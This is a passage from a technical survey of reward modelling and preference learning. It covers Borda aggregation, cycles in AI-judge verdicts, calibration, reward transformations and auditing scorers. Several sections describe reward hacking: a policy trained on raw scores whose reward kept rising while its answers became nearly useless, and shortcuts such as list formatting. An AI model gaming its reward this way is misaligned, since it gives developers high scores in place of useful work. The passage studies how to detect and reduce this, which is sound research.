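The Borda count is arguably fair because it counts every verdict equally, so judges cannot gain influence by exaggerating how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The alternative, adding up log-odds gaps from different groups, assumes that consistency measures intensity equally well in each group. A gap of 10 shows that the minority choose A very consistently, not that they would suffer five times as much as the majority from losing.

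Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable. Suppose 40% of judges rank five responses A, C, D, E, B and 60% rank them B, C, D, E, A, and every judge always follows their ranking. C comes first with a Borda count of 0.75, against 0.60 for B, although 60% of judges prefer B to C. Critics object that this rewards bland answers. C's lead also depends on the presence of D and E, which no judge ranks above C. Without them, B would come first with 0.60, against 0.50 for C.

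Borda does not prevent every kind of manipulation either. If the judges who like B falsely marked D and E above C in 60% of comparisons, C's count would fall to 0.57 and B would come first.

The objection to Borda is that it ignores how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For the others, that information may determine whether they can afford college. A scorer trained on comparisons would rank answers about the grant lower, while one trained by regression on each user's true utility would rank them higher.

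A judge's contribution to the Borda count is the response's percentile in that judge's own ranking. Fitting a reward model to comparisons from mixed groups therefore loses the same information as converting each judge's ratings to ranks. If the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response, Borda and average utility still rank responses in the same order. In general, though, no algorithm can recover the order by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because different utilities can produce the same comparisons.

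*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a limit on this loss for judges whose rankings follow an extension of Bradley–Terry. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a multiplier β inside the logistic function, the best response's average utility is at most β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) times that of Borda's choice. If the judges in the two groups give their less preferred response a utility of zero, β is 10 and the limit is about 10. The actual ratio is 4 to 1.2, or about 3.3.

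### How contradictions enter stored data

A dataset that grows over several years can collect contradictions without anyone noticing. If an early rubric favored detail and a later one favors brevity, judges may label the same pair of answers in opposite ways. Contradictions also arise when judges combine several criteria into one verdict but weigh them differently.

HH-RLHF mixes two criteria by design. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in one part of the dataset and the more harmless response in the other. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines three sources into 1.3 million comparisons of long answers. Two contain direct judgements by chatbot users and annotators. The third consists of preferences inferred from Reddit and Stack Exchange votes when a later comment scores higher than an earlier one. A comment may win those votes because it is funny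 or because it explains something carefully.

Replacing an AI judge can change preference labels as much as changing the rubric does, even within one model family. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked language models whom a runaway car should hit. The overall rankings from Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B correlated at only 0.06.

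Presentation order can create a cycle among equally good responses. Suppose a judge picks the first response in two thirds of comparisons, and the developer always presents the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A. The verdicts then form the cycle at the start of this section. Presenting each pair in both orders removes the cycle. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of order on JEV, a model that compared statements for political science research. Reversing the order changed the winner in 11.5% of pairs where JEV gave its choice a probability between 0.50 and 0.70, but in only 0.03% where the probability was between 0.85 and 0.95. JEV's probabilities therefore identify the pairs that are sensitive to order. Those of the small models that Yu and colleagues tested do not, because the models often contradicted themselves with high confidence.

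### Counting cycles

If a judge has compared every pair among n responses, the number of cyclic triples is

T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

where s_i is the number of wins for response i. The first term counts all triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats both others, and the sum counts those triples. Five responses with 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins give T = 10 − 8 = 2.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend the *coefficient of consistency*, a measure from 1940:

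ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for odd n and n(n² − 4)/24 for even n. It is 5 in the example, so ζ is 0.6. When a judge has compared only a random sample of pairs, the share of cycles among complete triples, those with all three pairs compared, is an unbiased estimate of the overall share. If the sample includes each pair with probability 0.4, about 6% of triples are complete.

The count needs a baseline. Coin flips produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula produces some too. For three responses the expected share is

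2 · P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) · P(C beats A)

With score gaps of 1 between neighbours, the probability of a cycle is 2 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 13%. The factor of 2 covers both directions of the cycle, which are equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model. With independent repeated verdicts, a developer can test whether the directions are equally likely. In the two-thirds example, A–B–C–A appears in 8/27 of repetitions and its reverse in only 1/27.

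A judge with few cycles is not necessarily reliable, since one that always prefers the alphabetically first response would have none. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compare rankings from independent runs. Of three small models ranking people for housing or emergency care, Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings agreed best between runs. Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cycles stayed constant as they included more people, whereas it fell in a Bradley–Terry simulation. This difference is weak evidence about the judges, because the people were random subsets of fixed sets, and random subsets have the same expected share of cycles at every size. In the simulation, each new item widened the range of scores.

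Cycles also miss milder contradictions. Chawla and colleagues test *strong stochastic transitivity*: if judges prefer i to j and j to k, they should prefer i to k at least as often as the larger of those two probabilities. They order the items by Borda count and average the shortfall over all triples:

shortfall = max(0, max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik)

Every model that gives each response a single score and adds independent, identically distributed noise satisfies this condition, so a shortfall beyond sampling error rules out all such models, including Bradley–Terry. The two-thirds cycle has a shortfall of 1/3.

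### Residuals and separate fits

Most preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so they contain no triples to count. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, base their tests on residuals, the differences between observed results and fitted ones:

R = Σ n_ij · (observed average_ij − fitted gap_ij)²

where n_ij is the number of comparisons of a pair. They split any set of average differences into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they cannot. In the two-thirds cycle, the log-odds around the loop are 0.69 each and all of it is cyclic. Without a loop, R is always zero.

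Residuals by judge can reveal disagreement without loops. Choose a feature, such as length, and let v be 1 if the judge picked the longer response and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability that the pooled scorer gives to that choice. For each judge, calculate

z = Σ (v − p) / √(Σ p(1 − p))

preferably on pairs that the scorer did not train on. If a judge follows the pooled scores, z has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose the longer response plays the part of B in the two-group example, so p is 0.53. Over 20 such pairs, a judge from the minority would average about −4.7 and one from the majority about 3.2, although the residuals of the whole population average zero.

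If the developer knows when a rubric or judge model changed, the simplest check is to train one scorer on each part of the data and test both on the same held-out pairs:

excess loss = loss on part 2 after training on part 1 − loss on part 2 after training on part 2

The developer should repeat the calculation with random halves of the same size to see how much excess loss comes from limited data. The parts should also cover similar prompts, or a change of topic could look like a change of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HH-RLHF. A scorer trained on the helpfulness pairs ordered 72.6% of helpfulness test pairs correctly, while one trained on the harmlessness pairs ordered 49.5% of them correctly, about the same as guessing.

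### Measured rates

People seem to rarely contradict themselves when the choice is simple. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity in human and animal data as relatively scarce. In *Individual preferences for certain types of spirals*, only one of 80 participants made cyclic choices among three spirals, while random choices would have produced about 20. The other 79 split into three groups of similar size, each with a different favourite. The pooled Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 0.38 and 0.66 show only a mild overall order. Disagreement between groups of people may therefore be a bigger problem than individual inconsistency, though three spirals are much easier to compare than long answers.

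Several groups have measured AI judges. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared answers from sets of three chatbots. Together with the results for JEV and those of Jahan and colleagues, the rates are:

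| Judge | Material | Contradictory triples |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | Statements | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Summaries | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Summaries | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Summaries | 2.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Summaries | 4.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Chatbot answers | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Long answers | 15.3% |

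The studies differ in material, method and what they count as a violation, so the table does not rank the judges. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a violation when a judge declares A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Judges who overlook small differences will do this often, without any cycle in their preferences.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were most often contradictory when all three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's contradiction rate was near that of random choice throughout, which suggests it could hardly distinguish between the answers.

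Gupta and Kumar stress that although cycles are rare overall, 33–50% of documents had at least one for coherence, and up to 67% had one for fluency. But each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so Qwen's 2.2% cycle rate averages more than one cycle per document. If cycles fell at random, about 70% of its documents would have had at least one, but only 50% did. The cycles are therefore concentrated in certain documents, which a developer could send to human judges. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not make the rankings agree better with people.

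A single score can also fit poorly when cycles are rare. Only 0.8% of JEV's triples were cyclic, but 19.8% of those tested for strong transitivity failed. Chawla and colleagues had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, two about facts and two about jokes and moral choices, and in nearly every case rejected the hypothesis that one noisy score explained the model's choices. The contradictions persisted with the prompt and presentation order fixed.

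In their study of rating distributions, Wang and colleagues found that scoring each response separately makes cycles almost disappear. Sorting responses by one number can never produce a cycle, so this is not evidence of better judgement. Asking for a written explanation before a direct comparison made the verdicts more accurate but also increased cycles.

### Models that can represent contradictions

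A model that reads both responses together can give any probability to any pair, so it can reach the loss of 0.637 on the cycle. But it doesn't score responses individually, so a developer cannot apply a cut-off. Picking the best of eight responses by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders, and there may be no overall winner. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* collects results on four benchmarks, where a 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with paired input averaged 69.0% and another of the same size with a Bradley–Terry score averaged 68.6%. Such benchmarks mostly record one correct order per pair, so a model gains little on them by representing cycles.

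A vector-valued scorer still processes each response separately. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design that turns each response into a vector v of length 1 and scores a pair by

s(i, j) = v_iᵀ R v_j, where R is built from blocks with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0)

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so presentation order cannot affect the predicted preference. With a single block, each vector is a point on a circle and s is the sine of the angle between the two responses. If A lies 120° ahead of B, B 120° ahead of C and C 120° ahead of A, then s = 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Multiplying s by 0.8 before applying the logistic function gives each of these preferences a predicted probability of 2/3, which fits the cycle exactly.

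*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) found that such a model, built on Gemma 2B, predicted cyclic preferences better than a Bradley–Terry scorer on datasets constructed to contain cycles. A single score can order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly. The test confirms that the design works, but not that it is necessary for ordinary data. Users also lose the single ranking and must add a rule for choosing among candidates, such as comparing each one's average win rate against the others.

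A distributional scorer predicts a range of scores for each response. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the loss when A beats B is

−log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The first version cannot represent a cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. It can represent mild cycles, but if scores are drawn independently, the three winning probabilities in a cycle of three responses cannot all exceed about 0.62.

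The spread gives another diagnostic, the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

On HH-RLHF, the first version had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for both together. The version with fixed levels had values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. These values can be meaningfully compared only within a version, and random labelling errors can also cause a low value.

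Siththaranjan and colleagues also compared the scorers on jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They counted how often each scorer preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs:

| Scorer | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
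| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

When they scored responses by the mean, both versions that predicted a distribution chose harmful answers more often than the single-score model, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that are good by one criterion and bad by another. This lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the single-score model. The test did not compare this method with the obvious alternative of training separate helpfulness and harmlessness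 scorers and using the lower of the two scores. That alternative would require knowing which criterion produced each label, which HH-RLHF records but many datasets do not.

*DARC* applies a similar penalty when choosing among finished responses. If R is a response's value to a randomly chosen user, it maximises

V = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βR)]

where a larger β gives more weight to dissatisfied users. Suppose the minority in the two-group example values A at 10 and B at 0, and the majority values A at 0 and B at 2. With β = 1, V is 0.51 for A and 0.73 for B. A compromise worth 1.5 to everyone would have a V of 1.5 and win, although A's average value is 4. The method therefore needs values on a shared scale, which pooled comparisons do not supply.

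Separate scorers for each group preserve disagreements that pooling hides, but each trains on less data, and someone still has to decide how much weight each group gets. When nobody recorded the groups, a mixture can estimate them. Chawla and colleagues assume that each verdict comes from one of up to five sets of scores:

P(i beats j) = Σ_k π_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(r_ik − r_jk)]

Here π_k is the share of verdicts from set k and α_k is the share of those verdicts that are random. In each test, all comparisons of a fifth of the pairs were hidden and predicted from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single set of scores in most cases, with the largest gains on moral choices and the half-lives of isotopes.

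For human moral choices, one set of scores, or component, accounted for 59% of verdicts and favoured saving children and pregnant women. A second accounted for 26% and favoured doctors and executives, and a third accounted for 15%. But a component need not represent a group or a set of values. It can also reflect confusion about a fact, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations. Two components with a combined weight of 41% placed Denver third among 50 cities, while the main one placed it 41st. The method also recovered simulated components well only when there were four or fewer, and some of its fits to real models found nearly five.

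Developers can instead remove the contradictory comparisons, as *ELSPR* (2025) does when training AI judges. Like filtering by agreement, this can delete real disagreement between groups along with careless verdicts.

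## Which uses the learned scores can support

A scorer trained on imperfect labels can still be useful if its user relies only on what the training targets determined. The table arranges four uses roughly from the least to the most demanding:

| Use | What must be right | Targets that justify it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best response to a prompt | Order within the prompt | Comparisons, or ratings of responses to the same prompt | Accuracy on held-out pairs, and the quality of the picks |
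| Stating how sure a preference is | The probability each gap implies | Several unfiltered verdicts per pair, or accurate soft labels | Calibration on new verdicts |
| Averaging scores or adding scorers | The size of gaps, in one unit | The same, from similar judges throughout, or ratings on an evenly spaced scale | Whether a given gap means the same odds on every topic and for every scorer |
| Accepting everything above 0.7 | Level across prompts | Ratings on a shared scale, comparisons between prompts, or verdicts on whether a response is acceptable | The share of accepted responses that people find acceptable, for each kind of prompt |

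As Sun and colleagues argue, picking a response only requires scores that rank the responses in the right order, so plain comparisons are enough, even if they leave the gaps between scores far too large.

Calculating a preference probability from two scores requires the gap between them to be the right size. Single hard labels do not determine that size, and best-of-N pairs, margin terms and filtering by agreement all change it. A developer can correct the gaps with one multiplier fitted to held-out verdicts if they are all distorted by about the same factor, but not if the distortion varies from pair to pair.

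Adding two scorers' outputs requires their score gaps to be in the same unit. Suppose a developer trains a helpfulness scorer only on pairs where three judges agreed, which triples the log-odds, and a safety scorer on unfiltered pairs. Helpfulness then counts three times as much in the sum as the developer intended. Comparing two policies by their average score is fair only if both answer the same prompts, so that each prompt's arbitrary level cancels out.

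### A cut-off across prompts

Suppose a scorer gives two poems scores of 3.0 and 2.5, and two answers to a tax question scores of 1.0 and 0.0. A developer maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and keeps every response above 0.7. A second scorer is identical except that it adds 5 to both tax scores:

| Response | First scorer | Mapped to 0–1 | Second scorer | Mapped to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
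| Poem A | 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.14 |
| Poem B | 2.5 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| Tax answer A | 1.0 | 0.33 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Tax answer B | 0.0 | 0.00 | 5.0 | 0.71 |

Both scorers have a gap of 0.5 between the poems and 1.0 between the tax answers, so both have losses of 0.47 and 0.31 on the two pairs. But the first scorer passes only the poems, and the second passes only the tax answers. Same-prompt comparisons determine only the gaps, so they cannot show which scorer is right.

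A mapped score of 0.83 gives only a position between the lowest and highest scores in the set, not an absolute grade. Applying a sigmoid to the raw scores would not produce absolute grades either, because tax answer B would get 0.50 with the first scorer and 0.99 with the second, although both scorers fit the same verdicts.

Roitman recommends adding a calibration layer before using scores for routing or safety checks. The layer needs labels for whether responses are acceptable. Even then, a single curve from score to probability can be right on average but wrong for each kind of prompt. If, at a score of 2, people accept 90% of poems but only 50% of tax answers, and the two are equally common, the curve gives 70% for both. Because a scorer uses the same weights for every prompt, its scores may happen to be comparable across kinds of prompt, but only labels from each kind can confirm this.

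Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect the missing evidence by letting annotators reject every response on offer. Rejection has a fixed score of 0, so

P(annotator picks response i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(R_j))

If two responses score 1 and −1, the model predicts that annotators will pick the first 67% of the time, pick the second 9% of the time and reject both 24% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores keeps the gap at 2 but lowers the predicted rejection rate to 0.2%, which would not match the recorded rejections. A score above 0 means that annotators are more likely to pick the response than to reject it. Their standards can differ between prompts, so a poem and a tax answer with the same score are equally acceptable but not necessarily equally good.

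Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing such data. If annotators see one response at a time and accept 90% of them, resampling the records to an even split of acceptances and rejections lowers every score by 2.2, so a response that 90% of annotators would accept scores 0. HelpSteer2-Preference used such rejections only to discard data.

In Rho and Lee's experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, best-of-N selection let through more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1. With more candidates, a scorer has more chances to overrate a bad one. Generating candidates in small batches and returning one only if it passed a calibrated threshold cut these failures by 70%. Sentiment is an unusually simple standard of quality, so the improvement may be smaller on open-ended requests.

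### Reward scale and the drift penalty

With a drift penalty of strength τ, the best policy gives two responses to the same prompt the relative probability

π(A) / π(B) = π_start(A) / π_start(B) · exp((r_A − r_B) / τ)

A constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out, so this use does not need score levels to be comparable across prompts. The size of the gaps between scores matters, but only relative to τ. With τ = 1, if A scores 2 higher than B, training multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by 7.4. Doubling every score raises this factor to 55, as would halving τ.

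Rescaling the scores therefore also changes the strength of the penalty. If a developer maps raw scores with a range of 40 to 0–1, a gap of 2.2 becomes 0.055. With τ still at 1, the factor falls from 9 to 1.06, and training barely changes the policy. One value of τ usually serves all prompts, so gaps on different topics should be in the same unit. Otherwise the policy will change least on topics where careless judges made the gaps too small.

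Some algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), remove the reward unit themselves. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards within that group. Like other per-prompt standardisation, this magnifies trivial differences between rewards.

### Transforming scores with a reference response

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the goal of producing responses that count as good. Their target policy is

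π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · P(y is good)^(1/τ)

Penalised training produces this policy if the reward is log P(y is good). They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is then

log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Both responses answer the same prompt, so their scores contain the same unknown constant c(x), and subtracting one score from the other removes it. This matters when the reward is a nonlinear function of the score. The log-sigmoid, for example, is almost a straight line far below 0 and almost flat far above it. Without this centring, c(x) would determine which part of the curve a prompt's scores fall on.

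The flat part of the log-sigmoid limits the reward for improving responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Few readers would notice the difference, but with raw scores and τ = 1, training multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01.

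Wang and colleagues trained scorers with 220 million parameters on the helpfulness and harmlessness data of HH-RLHF, and used them to train a small PaLM 2 model. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that", and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's responses to each prompt. Policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than policies trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The policies trained on the transformed reward also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

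Neither half of the transformation helped by itself in the helpfulness task. Centring alone made no difference, which fits the theory, because subtracting the same constant from all of a prompt's scores does not change the best policy. The log-sigmoid alone, with 0 as the reference for every prompt, did worse than raw scores.

The transformation also changes how two scorers' rewards combine. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the helpfulness reference and a 90% chance of beating the harmlessness reference. Another has chances of 45% and 99%. The log-odds add up to 4.39 for both, so adding raw scores ranks them equally. The transformed rewards add up to log 0.81 and log 0.45, so training favours the first by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. This sum outperformed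 a weighted sum of raw scores both in reinforcement learning and when picking the best of up to 191 responses.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. This is the scorer's probability that a response beats one from the starting model. The reward stays between 0 and 1, and it rises fastest at the beginning of training, when the policy still resembles the starting model and r − r_ref is near 0.

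They compared this with other transformations on Gemma 2 2B and UltraFeedback prompts, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After one pass over the data, DeepSeek-V3 judged how often each policy beat the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 and graded it on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark:

| Reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score | Average length |
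|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised with a running mean | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Min–max with running limits | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid against a reference | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the policy's answers became nearly useless. Much of the difference between the rows may come from the reward's scale, since raising the drift penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, or capping the raw score, also improved the win rate. Min–max scaling came close to the best result without a reference response. Because it is linear, it does not need one to cancel the prompt's constant. For curved transformations, centred versions did better than uncentred ones, in line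 with Wang and colleagues' ablation. The table shows each policy only at the end of the pass, which puts rewards whose policies peaked earlier at a disadvantage.

The sigmoid's advantage was smaller under GRPO than under PPO. GRPO lacks the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the rewards. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that bounded rewards help partly by making the rewards easier for the critic to predict.

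### Scores that stay within one task

Several methods from 2026 build rewards only from comparisons within a task. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents that get a reward of 1 if their fix passes the tests and 0 otherwise. When every attempt at a task fails, all rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing from those attempts. The researchers therefore had the agent's own model compare the failed attempts at each task, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts.

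These scores have no common scale across tasks, so they standardised them within each task, set scores close to the mean to zero, compressed the rest into a range of −0.15 to 0.15, and added the result to the test reward. This range is narrow enough that a failed attempt can never receive a higher total reward than a successful one.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the method raised the success rate of Qwen3 14B from 32.1% to 34.7% and that of Qwen3 32B from 34.4% to 35.5%. Random bonuses of the same size did not help the 14B model. The reported deviations of about one point measure variation across repeated evaluations, not across repeated training runs. The judge also saw a correct fix for each task, which may explain part of the gain.

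*EnGRICH* (2026) ranks the responses to one prompt in a tournament where a response drops out after two losses, and converts the ranks to normalised rewards. This keeps the order of the responses but discards how much better one is than another. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes scoring a group by comparing every response with one randomly chosen member, in both orders. For eight responses, this takes 14 comparisons instead of the 56 needed to compare every pair. The shared opponent serves the same purpose as the reference response in the sigmoid reward.

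### Auditing a finished scorer

An audit can start with accuracy on held-out pairs, grouped by how far apart the responses are in quality. When GPT-5 compared responses directly in Landesberg's study, its accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with small differences to 94.1% on pairs with large ones. A judge with these two accuracies would score 73% on a test set where three quarters of the pairs had small differences, and 87% on one where a quarter did. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the test set as well as the scorer. The developer should also group pairs by the gap between the scores the scorer assigns to the two responses. If accuracy does not rise with this gap, the size of the gap cannot be used as a measure of confidence.

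The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, which *RewardUQ* (2026) applies to preference probabilities. The developer sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability, takes the difference between prediction and outcome in each bin, and averages the differences, weighted by the number of pairs. Suppose 1,000 new verdicts give this result:

| Predicted probability | Pairs | Scorer's favourite won | Difference |
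|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 58% | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 80% | 0.15 |

The error is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.083. The scorer is overconfident, mostly on pairs with wide score gaps. Halving every gap changes the predictions to 0.55, 0.67 and 0.81 and cuts the error to 0.026, without changing which item in any pair scores higher.

A scorer can have a low calibration error and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always predicts the average outcome has no calibration error. A scorer that gives every response the same score would do this on randomly ordered pairs, because it predicts a 50% chance that either response is preferred. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, is worse for this scorer (0.25) than for the overconfident one in the table (0.22).

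Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where a scorer must find the best of four responses. They turned the four scores into probabilities by dividing exp(r) for each score r by the sum of all four exponentials. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest that in the last two areas one small error can make a response wrong, so confidence predicts correctness less well. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores does not change these probabilities, so the test cannot justify a score cut-off.

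Checking a cut-off requires quality labels for individual responses. Such labels can also improve training. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a calibration error on RewardBench of 26.7% for the untrained Qwen2.5 32B model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% after training that also used quality labels. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%. For a cut-off, Rho and Lee recommend reporting the share of accepted responses that are truly acceptable and the share of unacceptable responses that are accepted. Calculating both for each kind of prompt would reveal the shift in the poem and tax example.

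The developer should also calculate correlation with reference ratings within prompts, where GPT-5's fell from 0.47 to 0.27 in Landesberg's study.

Held-out pairs cannot show what happens when a policy or a search optimizes for high scores. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want. The simplest test is to take the highest-scoring of 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses and have people or a separate judge grade the picks. The picks' average score will rise as the number of responses grows, so only the outside grades can show when selection stops helping. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) runs this test with 16 candidates and also trains a small policy with PPO, then compares the reward model rankings from both tests with the models' benchmark accuracy.

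As another stress test, Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the pairs on which their ten scorers differed most after min–max scaling. The resulting ranking of scorers differed considerably from the RewardBench 2 ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last, agreeing with the judge on 24.9% of its pairs, while the best scorer agreed on 91.6%. These rates are relative and average 50% across the ten scorers, because when two scorers rank a pair in opposite orders, one of them must match the judge.

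### Pairwise accuracy and results after optimisation

Pairwise accuracy is a poor predictor of which reward model trains the best policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They used a separate reward model as the ground truth for measuring both the reward models' accuracy and the policies' improvement. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They found similar trends when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the policies.

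Part of the explanation is that errors differ in how much they affect training. In a simplified model of reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, a response's log-probability, before normalisation, grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Suppose the policy produces an excellent response (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62, so the growth rates are 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28 for the mediocre one. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the scorer wrongly gives that response −1, its growth rate falls to slightly below zero, and the policy moves directly towards the excellent one. Any resulting misranking of mediocre and bad responses would still lower the scorer's pairwise accuracy.

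Other errors hardly matter because the policy almost never writes the responses involved, or because those responses score below its average anyway. Shang and colleagues propose a modified accuracy that doesn't count a wrong order as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. It must be calculated separately for each policy, since the same scoring error can be harmless for one and harmful for another. A developer choosing between reward models can use pairwise accuracy to rule out poor ones, but should compare the rest in short training runs with the intended policy.
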